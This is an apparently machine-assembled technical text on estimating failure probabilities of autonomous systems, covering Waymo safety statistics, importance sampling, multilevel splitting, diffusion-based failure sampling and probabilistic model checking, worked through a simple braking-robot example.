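A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale. Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. That fleet would still have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and one that large would already be in public use.

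Waymo's robotaxis have nearly covered the shortest of the three distances for deaths, 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March. NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, in San Francisco in January 2025, and Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026, without proof that Waymo caused any of them. RAND's benchmark for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault. If each of the three crashes counts as one death, the distance needed to show a rate no higher than the benchmark rises to about 711 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

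The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%. That figure is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so even if the human figure is correct, an exact interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

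The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked an earlier part of the record. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, the insurers' trade association, wants claims data on causes and repair costs, among other things, before its members price automated miles differently.

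Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it gives little information about freeways. In November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The low crash rate and the ban are compatible because a failure rate is an average over a particular mix of situations, and a different mix can have a very different rate.

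### A provable bound on residual risk

He et al. argue that robots, self-driving cars and other embodied AI systems should meet a provable limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, rather than a standard of absolute safety. They say nobody has been able to prove that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic, because the proofs take too much computation and rely on assumptions so cautious that they reject safe systems. Ordinary simulation is practical but can underestimate the risk because the simulator differs from the world. They propose proving that the failure rate is below a threshold θ, then lowering θ as the system improves.

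Their plan combines proof with sampling. Engineers first identify the situations in which they can prove that the system never fails. They then sample from the rest and show that

observed failure rate + sampling error + system-model error + environment-model error < θ

For the braking robot, θ = 1% and the observed failure rate is 0.86%. With 100,000 runs, the sampling error is about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves 0.08 points for both kinds of model error combined. If the real sensor misreads 2% of the time at cell 1 instead of 1%, the failure rate rises by 0.14 points and exceeds the threshold. The 100 readings at that cell are compatible with a misreading rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, so no number of simulations could show whether the robot's failure rate is below the threshold.

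He and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may take an impractical number of runs when the risk is very low, that the gap between a simulated system and the real one has complex causes, and that the real distribution of situations is hard to measure. They suggest ways to estimate each error but give no general method that bounds them all. For now, only the sampling error has a proven bound, and any estimate of the total error depends on how well engineers have measured the other errors.

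The choice of θ is also open to dispute. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that matching human drivers is a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" to expand. A car could also be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous near schools, which a single threshold for all driving would not reveal. Separate thresholds for each situation would reveal this, but each would need its own evidence.

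### Why a changed policy restarts the count

Every bound in this section applies to one fixed policy. If engineers change the policy after 200 clean runs and then add 100 more clean runs, only the last 100 test the new version. They give a bound of 3%, not the 0.99% that 300 clean runs of the new version would give.

Under the ISO example, a system fails the test if a failure occurs before the end, and if the failure is serious enough, the engineers must modify the system and start a new test. Repeated attempts make it more likely that some version passes by chance. A system that fails in 1% of runs passes a 300-run test 4.9% of the time. If a team tests 14 versions that all have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The team therefore has to report how many versions it tested, or require a longer test of the last one.

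Reimer makes the same objection to Waymo's record, because the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It explains that splitting them would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. The combined figure fairly measures the service's effect so far, but it averages over many policies, and the latest could be better or worse than that average.

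A fleet of this size can test a new release fairly quickly for some outcomes. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show a lower rate. At 50 million miles a quarter, that takes about four weeks if every car runs the same release. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take more than 16 months, and the software will probably change before then.

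Restarting a simulation takes only computing time, but estimating the failure rate takes more runs as the policy improves. The repair described in the previous section cuts the robot's failure probability from 0.86% to 0.30%, which raises the number of runs needed to estimate it to within 10% from about 11,500 to about 33,500.

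## Estimating rare failures by making them more frequent

Ordinary simulation of a good system spends nearly all its runs on safe outcomes. Importance sampling raises the probability of disturbances that lead to failure, simulates the system under these altered probabilities, and then corrects the result. The altered distribution of runs, q(τ), is the proposal. Each run gets a weight,

w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)

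so a run that is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the models counts as a tenth of a run. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the number of all runs:

P_fail ≈ (1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) × 1{τᵢ ∉ ψ}

The proposal q generates a failing run τ with probability q(τ), and that run adds p(τ)/q(τ) when it occurs. Its average contribution is therefore p(τ), and summing over all failing runs gives P_fail. This holds for any proposal that gives every possible failing run a nonzero probability.

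The proposal determines how much the estimate varies. If the proposal is the failure distribution itself, which contains only failing runs, each with probability p(τ)/P_fail, then every weight equals P_fail and a single run gives the exact answer. Writing down this proposal requires already knowing P_fail, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### A robot that fails more than half the time

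Suppose a validator raises every misreading and slide probability of the braking robot, at both cell 2 and cell 1, to 0.5. The four failing runs then have these weights:

| Failing run | Probability under the models | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| misreading, slide | 0.00495 | 0.125 | 0.0396 |
| slide, slide | 0.0022275 | 0.0625 | 0.03564 |
| misreading, misreading | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
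| slide, misreading | 0.00045 | 0.125 | 0.0036 |

The robot now fails in 56% of runs instead of 0.86%. A run's squared contribution to the estimate has a mean of Σ p(τ) w(τ), summed over the failing runs, which is 0.000281. Subtracting P_fail² leaves a variance of 0.000207, and dividing that by P_fail² gives 2.78. The relative error of the estimate with N runs is therefore √(2.78/N), which falls to 10% after about 280 runs. Ordinary simulation needs about 41 times as many runs for the same error.

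### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the validator forgets that the brakes can slip at cell 2 and builds a proposal in which they always hold there. The two failing runs that begin with a slide never occur, so the estimate converges to 0.00495 + 0.001 = 0.00595, which is 31% too low.

The estimate and its standard error don't reveal the mistake. After 10,000 runs, the usual 95% interval is 0.0057 to 0.0062, well below the true value of 0.0086, and further runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A high failure rate doesn't show that the estimate is right either. If the sensor always misread, every run would fail in the same way, and the estimate would be exactly 0.001 each time.

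One check is that the weights of all runs, including the safe ones, should average 1. In this example they average 0.955, because the proposal leaves out the 4.5% of runs in which the robot slides at cell 2. That gap is obvious with 10,000 runs. If the missing runs had a total probability of one in a million, the average would be 0.999999, which is too close to 1 to detect the difference with any practical number of runs.

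A proposal that makes a failure possible but far too rare is almost as bad as one that makes it impossible. If the robot slides at cell 2 with probability 0.001 under the proposal, the estimate is correct on average, but in 280 runs there is a 90% chance that no failing run includes such a slide. When one does, its weight can be 17.8, which alone adds 0.064 to the estimate, about seven times the true failure probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

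The standard precaution is a defensive mixture, which draws a share α of the runs from the proposal and the rest from the ordinary models. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the proposal without slides at cell 2 gives the right answer, but it needs about 7,600 runs to reach a 10% error, which is not much better than ordinary simulation. Adding the same precaution to the good proposal raises the number of runs needed from 280 to about 630.

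### The cross-entropy method

A validator can't list all the failing runs of a real system, so an algorithm has to find the proposal. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of proposals with adjustable parameters θ, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve. It looks for the member closest to the failure distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average of log q_θ(τ) over failing runs, so the method fits the proposal to examples of failure.

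At the start there may be no such examples. As Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, explain, the method therefore works through a series of easier targets:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current proposal.
2. Keep a fixed share of them, those with the lowest robustness.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs it kept, using their weights.
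4. Repeat until the kept runs are all failures, then estimate the failure probability from the final proposal.

Suppose the method can adjust the robot's misreading and slide probabilities at each cell, simulates 1,000 runs per round, and keeps the 5% with the lowest robustness. In the first round only about nine runs fail, so the cut-off is a robustness of 0.5 and the method keeps all the runs that reached cell 1, about 145. Of these, 69% misread at cell 2 and the rest slid there, so under the refitted proposal the robot always either misreads or slides at cell 2.

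In the second round, every run reaches cell 1 and about 60 go over the edge, which is more than 5%. The method refits to those failures, raising the misreading probability at cell 1 from 0.01 to about 0.17 and the slide probability to 1. Apart from sampling error, this is the ideal proposal. If the method had kept the lowest 10% of runs, it would have stalled in the second round, because only 6% of runs fail and the robot's robustness takes no value between 0.5 and −0.5.

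The robot is an easy case because the family of proposals includes the ideal one. A single bell curve can't cover two separate groups of failures without also covering the safe runs between them, so it may cover only one group. An early round can also discard a kind of failure whose near misses score well.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting treats a rare failure as a chain of more common events, in which robustness falls below a series of decreasing thresholds, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. It doesn't need a formula for a proposal distribution. If one run in ten falls below the first threshold, one in ten of those falls below the second, and so on for six stages, the failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

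The algorithm simulates a batch of ordinary runs, sets the first threshold so that the lowest tenth fall below it, and discards the rest. It then copies the remaining runs and makes small random changes to their disturbances. It rejects any change that takes a run back above the threshold, and accepts or rejects the others according to how likely the new disturbances are. This procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, produces a full batch of runs below the first threshold. The algorithm then sets the second threshold and repeats the process.

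Ordinary simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in a million to within 10%. Splitting can divide the estimate into six stages, each with a probability of 0.1. With N runs per stage, the squared relative error of each stage is 9/N, and the six add up to roughly 54/N. A 10% error therefore takes 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in all. The true number is higher because this calculation treats the runs as independent, while copies of the same survivor resemble each other.

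For the braking robot, the two stages are reaching cell 1 (probability 0.145) and going over the edge from there (0.0595). If the simulator can restart from cell 1, getting the error down to 10% takes about 4,300 runs in total. Splitting reduces the number of runs less here than it does for rarer failures.

Splitting is an old idea, for which Kruse and colleagues cite a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. Structural engineers call a version of it subset simulation, which *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines with adaptive importance sampling. Splitting can still miss failures. The first threshold will probably eliminate a run that looks safe until its last moment, and Kruse and colleagues note that the random changes may take many iterations to reach every kind of failure.

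### Proposals that depend on the state

Under the ideal proposal, the robot misreads 69% of the time at cell 2 but only 17% at cell 1. If the proposal had to use the same misreading probability at both cells, the cross-entropy method would choose 43%, and reaching a 10% error would take about 63 runs instead of one. When runs are long, many more are needed because the weights from each step multiply. An excess of 5% at each of 200 steps changes a run's weight by a factor of about 17,000.

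In their December 2024 paper on failure probability, Delecki and colleagues let the proposal depend on the state. Their method, SPAIS, uses small neural networks that take the current state and return the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. If d(x|s) is the real distribution of disturbances in state s, the weight is

w(τ) = ∏ d(xₜ|sₜ) / q(xₜ|sₜ)

The sensor, policy and environment probabilities appear in both p(τ) and q(τ), so they cancel. The networks therefore only have to model one step at a time, instead of a complete list of disturbances.

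To train the networks, SPAIS keeps a set of runs and tries to replace each with a new run from the current proposal. It accepts the new run with probability min(1, w'/w), where w' and w are the weights of the new and old runs. After each round, it refits the networks to the updated set. Under the exact failure distribution, safe runs would have zero weight, so almost every new run would be rejected at first. During training, SPAIS therefore replaces the sharp boundary between safe and failing runs with a steep but smooth curve, which gives near misses a small weight. The final estimate uses the sharp boundary.

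Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with three other methods on four simulated systems: a controller keeping a pendulum upright against random pushes, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, an aircraft avoiding another whose climb rate varies, and an F-16's autopilot pulling out of a dive using faulty sensor readings. They gave each method ten trials of 50,000 runs. PG-AIS trains its proposal by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true probability, ± its spread across trials, with the average ignoring the sign of each error in brackets.

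| System | True probability | Ordinary simulation | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 ± 99 (81) | −54 ± 5 (53) | −41 ± 28 (47) | −4 ± 6 (6) |
| Crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 ± 36 (28) | −22 ± 11 (22) | −26 ± 55 (41) | −2 ± 13 (9) |
| Aircraft avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 ± 55 (54) | −18 ± 50 (26) | −91 ± 10 (91) | −5 ± 27 (18) |
| F-16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 ± 88 (74) | 63 ± 175 (113) | −91 ± 45 (94) | 6 ± 10 (9) |

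Cross-entropy had the same problem with the pendulum, a more realistic system, as with the robot's missing slide. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the fitted proposal pushed it in only one direction, so it missed about half the failure probability. All ten trials gave nearly the same wrong estimate. This version of cross-entropy ignored the pendulum's state, so it couldn't account for the fact that a push that topples a pendulum leaning left steadies one leaning right. SPAIS pushed the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning.

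The "true" probabilities are estimates from ten million ordinary runs. About 196 of the pendulum runs failed, which gives that estimate a relative error of 7%, so we can't tell from these data whether SPAIS's average error of −4% is a real bias.

Later work has mostly tried to make proposals more flexible. Kruse and colleagues used mixtures of several bell curves. Their version of the F-16 problem has 202 disturbances, and one unrestricted bell curve needs 20,503 numbers to describe how they vary together. Their restricted version needs only 1,617 because it assumes that most of the variation lies in eight directions. On four artificial problems with 40 to 200 disturbances, cross-entropy had an average error of 2.4% or less with the restricted curves, but missed nearly all of the failure probability with unrestricted ones.

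The F-16 could fail by stalling or by hitting the ground. The unrestricted curves found only stalls and underestimated the failure probability by at least 99.8%. The best restricted version found both kinds of failure, but after about 69,000 runs its estimate was still 49% too low on average. The true probability was 0.0006, so an estimate from the same number of ordinary runs would have had a relative error of about 15%. Ordinary simulation would therefore have been the better choice for failures of this frequency.

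Several newer methods generate disturbances with normalizing flows, neural networks that transform simple random numbers reversibly, so the probability of each disturbance is easy to compute. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies the cross-entropy method to the simple random numbers instead of the disturbances. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) fits several flows that repel each other, so that they cover different kinds of failure, and adds a defensive component. It reports accurate estimates on benchmark problems with several separate failure regions.

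### Bayesian surrogates for slow simulators

If each simulation is slow, running even a few thousand may take too long. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a Gaussian process that predicts which inputs cause failure, then compute the failure probability from its predictions. In each round, their algorithm simulates three inputs: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe and failing, and one from the predicted failure region.

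One test of this method used a neural network that detects runways in camera images, and varied the aircraft's distance and angle of approach in a flight simulator. Of 999 simulations, 571 ended in failure, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. At that probability, ordinary simulation would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs.

The estimate leaves out any failure region that the surrogate misses. On a test problem with two separate failure regions, the average error was 94% when the algorithm simulated only inputs on the predicted boundary, and 4% when it used all three kinds of input. The runway study had only two inputs, so Moss and colleagues could add up the predictions on a 500-by-500 grid, but a grid like that is impossible for a list of 200 disturbances.

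Other methods use the surrogate only to choose a proposal and then simulate the real system, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes. If the surrogate is inaccurate, these methods need more runs, but their estimates remain correct on average as long as the proposal can still produce every failure.

### Guarantees from a finite number of runs

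Clopper and Pearson's exact intervals apply to counts of failures, so they don't work for weighted runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that does. With probability at least 1 − β,

P_fail ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. A defensive mixture guarantees that W is at most 1/(1 − α).

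In a test with a simulated car that must brake behind another, the true failure probability was about 0.00845. As the number of runs N grew, the gap between the bound on this probability and its true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N with importance sampling and roughly in proportion to 1/√N with ordinary simulation. For a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the true failure probability was about 0.0137. A million runs gave a bound of 0.0138 with importance sampling and 0.0143 without it.

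For the braking robot, the bound loses most of the advantage of importance sampling. With the good proposal, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, a typical set of 10,000 runs gives an upper bound of 1.09%, slightly worse than the 1.03% from 10,000 ordinary runs. With 100,000 runs, the bounds are 0.90% and 0.91%. No failing run in this mixture has a weight above 0.08, but the formula has to allow for weights of up to 2.

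The bound also requires independent runs from one fixed proposal, so a validator has to finish fitting the proposal before drawing fresh runs for the estimate. SPAIS doesn't meet this condition, because its estimate combines runs from every stage of training.

### What the failure distribution adds

The weighted runs that give the failure probability also show which failures are most common. The share of each kind of failure is its total weight divided by the total weight of all failing runs. For the braking robot, the shares before and after weighting are very different:

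| Failing run | Share of failures in the simulation | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|
| misreading, slide | 22% | 57% |
| slide, slide | 11% | 26% |
| misreading, misreading | 44% | 12% |
| slide, misreading | 22% | 5% |

The last column is the robot's failure distribution. An engineer who counted failures without weighting them would conclude that two misreadings in a row were the main problem.

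The distribution of failures helps an engineer decide what to repair, which the failure rate of 0.86% can't do alone. In this distribution, 83% of failures end with a slide at cell 1, and only 17% with a misreading there. But 69% of failures start with a misreading at cell 2, so both the brakes and the sensor look worth improving. Halving the slide probability would reduce the failure rate by 51%, while halving both misreading probabilities would reduce it by 38%. If the two improvements cost the same, the engineer should start with the brakes. Another robot could have the same failure rate but fail almost entirely because of its sensor, in which case better brakes would prevent few failures.

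### Sampling failures with diffusion models

An engineer cannot list the kinds of failure when a run has hundreds of disturbances, but can still draw examples from the failure distribution and study them. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) draws such examples with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic example remains. In the paper's method, DiFS, each example is a list of disturbances, and the user specifies the robustness of the resulting run.

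DiFS first trains the model on ordinary disturbances. It then has the model generate lists of disturbances for robustness values between the current threshold and failure, simulates them, and records their actual robustness values. It lowers the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs fall below it (30% for the F-16, 50% for the other systems), and retrains the model on low-scoring runs from all rounds so far. It stops when the threshold reaches failure.

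To judge the samples, the researchers collected 1,000 real failures of each system by ordinary simulation and defined a neighbourhood around each failure that extends to its fifth-nearest real failure. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated sample. Density measures how many neighbourhoods a typical generated sample falls into, scaled so that a good match scores about 1. A method that repeatedly produces the same realistic failure has high density but low coverage.

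One test system was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in two million runs. Collecting the real failures took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. DiFS reached a coverage of 0.88 with 100,000 simulations, while cross-entropy found no failures. Adaptive stress testing made the lander miss in 91% of runs, but its coverage was only 0.03.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the method to different starting situations. A simulated car crosses an intersection while another car approaches from one of four directions, and the disturbances are errors in the first car's estimate of the other's position and speed. The researchers trained one model per direction and compared it with cross-entropy:

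| Other car comes from | Ordinary failure rate | Failing share of samples: diffusion, cross-entropy | Density: diffusion, cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21%, 0% | 0.90, none | 0.80, none |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5%, 1.3% | 0.96, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9%, 0.7% | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6%, 1.4% | 0.89, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.38 |

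The diffusion model did best in the south scenario, where failures are rarest. Producing 1,000 failures there takes about 4,700 samples from the trained model, compared with nearly 700 million ordinary runs. In the north scenario, even after 90 hours of training, the model's samples failed only about six times as often as ordinary runs. In the west, more than half of the neighbourhoods contained no generated sample. The researchers set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the failure rates don't describe a real car.

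Coverage can also be misleading if it is calculated from disturbances instead of the resulting runs. In the F-16 experiment by Kruse and colleagues, the proposal with the highest coverage of disturbances, 0.89, was among those that never produced a ground collision. Calculating coverage also requires a large set of real failures, which a validator of a very safe system won't have.

DiFS also doesn't give a failure rate. Importance weights require the probability of each sample under the proposal, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. When Warner and colleagues applied DiFS to the commercial truck software, they found nine collisions in 300 runs but did not estimate how often collisions would occur. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so they attributed only the other five to the planner.

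Warner and colleagues looked for common causes by searching 300 failures from adaptive stress testing for shared patterns in the position errors. The failures fell into three groups, and errors along the road varied more between failures than sideways errors did. They computed a typical sequence of errors for each group, and replaying these sequences caused collisions again. An engineer can use such a sequence as a test case, though adaptive stress testing had found a narrower range of failures than DiFS.

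Failure samples can also help a car avoid accidents while driving. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, trained a faster model that generates 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds instead of 25. At each step, a planner uses the samples to predict where the other car might be in a collision, then chooses a path that stays as far from those positions as possible. In 130,000 simulated runs each, the original controller had 29 collisions and the new planner had 11. The faster model's coverage was lower in every scenario, falling from 0.90 to 0.20 in the north. Its samples also describe failures of the original controller, so the new planner may fail in ways that they don't include.

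## Computing the failure probability exactly in a finite model

The estimates in the previous two sections have sampling error because they come from a limited number of runs. If the state of the world, the observations and the policy's memory can each take only finitely many values, a validator can calculate the failure probability directly from the model, without simulation. The calculation covers every possible run, however rare. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking.

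### Joining the models and the policy into one chain

A policy with a finite memory m is called a finite-state controller. Joined to the sensor and the environment, it gives a finite Markov chain over the pairs (s, m). If m' is the updated memory, the transition probabilities are

P(s',m'|s,m) = [Σ p(o|s), over every o that changes m to m'] × [Σₐ π(a|m') p(s'|s,a)]

The first bracket is the probability of an observation that changes the memory from m to m'. The second is the probability that the policy's action then takes the world from s to s'. Together they define the product Markov chain. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) builds the same chain for policies that observe after each action instead of before it.

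The repaired braking robot brakes on its second step whatever the sensor reads, so it needs a memory that holds the step number as well as the latest reading. Many pairs of position and memory can never occur. For example, the robot is never at cell 1 on its first step. Software can therefore start from the initial pair and add only the pairs that the robot can reach.

### The equations for reaching failure

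Let h(x) be the probability of eventually failing from state x of the chain. Then

- h(x) = 1 if x is a failure
- h(x) = 0 if no failure can follow from x
- h(x) = Σ P(x'|x) h(x') for every other state, summing over the next states x'

The original braking robot needs no memory beyond its latest reading, so cells are enough. From cell 1, it goes over the edge if the sensor misreads, or if the sensor reads correctly and the brakes slip:

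h(1) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

From cell 2, it moves to cell 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so

h(2) = 0.145 × 0.0595 = 0.0086275

The robot always moves from 3 to 2, so its failure probability is 0.86%.

For a system this small, adding up the failing runs gives the same answer. Listing runs no longer works when a system can return to an earlier state. Suppose that after each safe stop, the robot backs up to cell 3 and tries again with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches off. A run can now include any number of trips, but one equation covers them all:

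h = 0.0086275 + 0.9913725 × 0.9 × h

The solution is h = 0.080, so the robot eventually goes over the edge in 8.0% of runs.

Large chains have millions of such equations, which software usually solves by value iteration. This method sets h to 0 everywhere except at failures, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand sides to get new ones. After k rounds, each value is the probability of failing within k steps, so it approaches the answer from below. It is hard to know when to stop. For the robot that keeps trying, with one trip per round, the value is 5.4% after ten rounds. A program that stops when a round adds less than 0.1 percentage points would return 7.2%, which is 0.8 points too low.

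*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that values approaching from one side do not show how far away the answer is. Interval iteration solves this with a second calculation that starts from 1 and approaches from above, so the answer always lies between the two. For the robot, the two bounds come within 0.1 percentage points of each other after 61 rounds. The upper calculation must first set h to 0 wherever failure is impossible. A halted robot stays halted, so its equation is h = h, and a starting value of 1 would stay at 1.

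Rare events can slow the calculation. In *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the guaranteed speed of interval iteration falls as the smallest transition probability in the chain gets smaller.

### What PRISM and Storm can handle

Engineers rarely write these equations themselves. They describe the system in a modelling language, and a model checker such as PRISM or Storm builds the chain and solves it. The usual query language is PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. P=?[F fail] means "what is the probability of eventually failing?", and P≤0.01[F fail] means "is that probability at most 1%?" *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives three possible outcomes of model checking. The property holds, the property is violated, or the computer runs out of time or memory. The paper also notes that standard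 value iteration is, strictly speaking, unsound, so Storm also offers sound methods and exact arithmetic with fractions.

Some queries need a time limit. Proma and colleagues model their warehouse vehicle as a chain of 16 situations and a failure state that it can never leave. The situations they list all have some chance of failure at each step, and no state represents a finished job. If the same is true of the rest, the vehicle eventually fails with probability 1, so it is more useful to compute the probability that it fails within a set time, such as an hour.

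Other specifications require a larger state. To check that the braking robot halts within one step of a "near" reading, we have to include in the chain's state whether the sensor read "near" on the previous step.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that algorithms using random numbers were correct. Engineers have since used it to compare two airbag designs against safety standards and to check pacemakers against models of the heart. The survey's largest example is an analysis of how Bluetooth devices find each other, with chains of more than 10 billion states. The model checker can handle chains of that size because it uses decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of the chain only once. Decision diagrams therefore work best on very regular systems.

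The number of states grows quickly because each new variable multiplies it. Six variables with 100 values each already give 10¹² combinations. Adding mud on the lens to the braking robot's model, for example, doubles the number of states. Suppose the lens is muddy in one run in ten. A muddy sensor misreads 55% of the time at cell 2 and 10% at cell 1, while a clean one misreads 5% of the time at cell 2 and never at cell 1. The average rates are still 10% and 1%, but the failure probability is now

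0.9 × 0.0975 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5725 × 0.145 = 0.0127

or 1.27% instead of 0.86%. The smaller chain's answer is exact for its own model, but too low for a robot whose lens gets muddy. An engineer who leaves out a variable to save memory can therefore introduce a larger error than the sampling error that the exact calculation removes.

### Interval Markov chains

So far, the calculation has treated the misreading rates as exactly 10% and 1%. If an engineer knows them only from 100 labelled readings at each cell, each rate is a confidence interval and the system is an interval Markov chain. Writing e₂ and e₁ for the misreading rates at cells 2 and 1, the failure probability is

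P_fail = (0.05 + 0.95 e₂) × (0.05 + 0.95 e₁)

Both factors grow with the misreading rates, so the best case uses the lower ends of the intervals and the worst case uses the upper ends.

| | e₂ | e₁ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 4.9% | 0.03% | 0.49% |
| Measured rates | 10% | 1% | 0.86% |
| Worst case | 17.6% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

Each interval has 95% confidence, so with at least 90% confidence, both are correct and at least 97.8% of runs are safe. The guarantee that Peper and colleagues compute also has one probability nested inside another.

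Two hundred labelled readings therefore aren't enough to certify that the robot meets a 1% limit, although it does. If the measured rates stayed the same, about 3,000 readings at each cell would bring the worst case down to 0.99%. If the engineer can take only 900 more readings, cell 1 is the better place to take them, because the worst case would fall to 1.5%, compared with 1.7% at cell 2.

These figures still assume that the brakes slip exactly 5% of the time. If that rate also came from a test, with five slips in 100 trials, its interval would be 1.6% to 11.3%. The failure probability would then lie between 0.1% and 4.3%, with at least 85% confidence.

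In a larger chain, a state can have many possible next states, and the worst case isn't obvious in advance. The usual algorithm gives every next state its minimum probability, then hands out the remainder, starting with the most dangerous state. Suppose there are three next states:

| Failure probability from there | Allowed transition probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
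| 10% | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0% | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 |

The worst-case failure probability is 0.1 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 8%. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) repeats this choice at every state in each round of interval iteration.

Sproston (2018), in *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains*, mentions two standard interpretations of the intervals. Each probability either has one fixed but unknown value or can change every time the system visits the state. Both interpretations give the same highest and lowest probabilities of reaching failure. According to *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017), ordinary Markov chains with fixed probabilities attain both values.

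The choice does matter when the same sensor rate appears in several places in the chain, as it can when the policy has memory. Kraske and colleagues describe a rover that checks the size and then the texture of sand before crossing it. The rover can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck if it tried to cross. Misreading the texture makes the rover cross if it has read the size correctly, but stay away if it has misread the size. No single texture error rate is the worst in both cases, but an interval Markov chain can use a high rate in the first case and a low rate in the second.

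Allowing separate rates can only make the worst case worse, so the bound remains safe. Kraske and colleagues show that the worst case takes polynomial time to compute with separate rates, while with one shared rate it can take exponential time, and no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. In their tests on three standard problems, separate rates did not make the result more pessimistic. Their largest chain, from a search for the largest sensor error the policy could tolerate, had 1.5 million states and took 31 minutes on a desktop computer.

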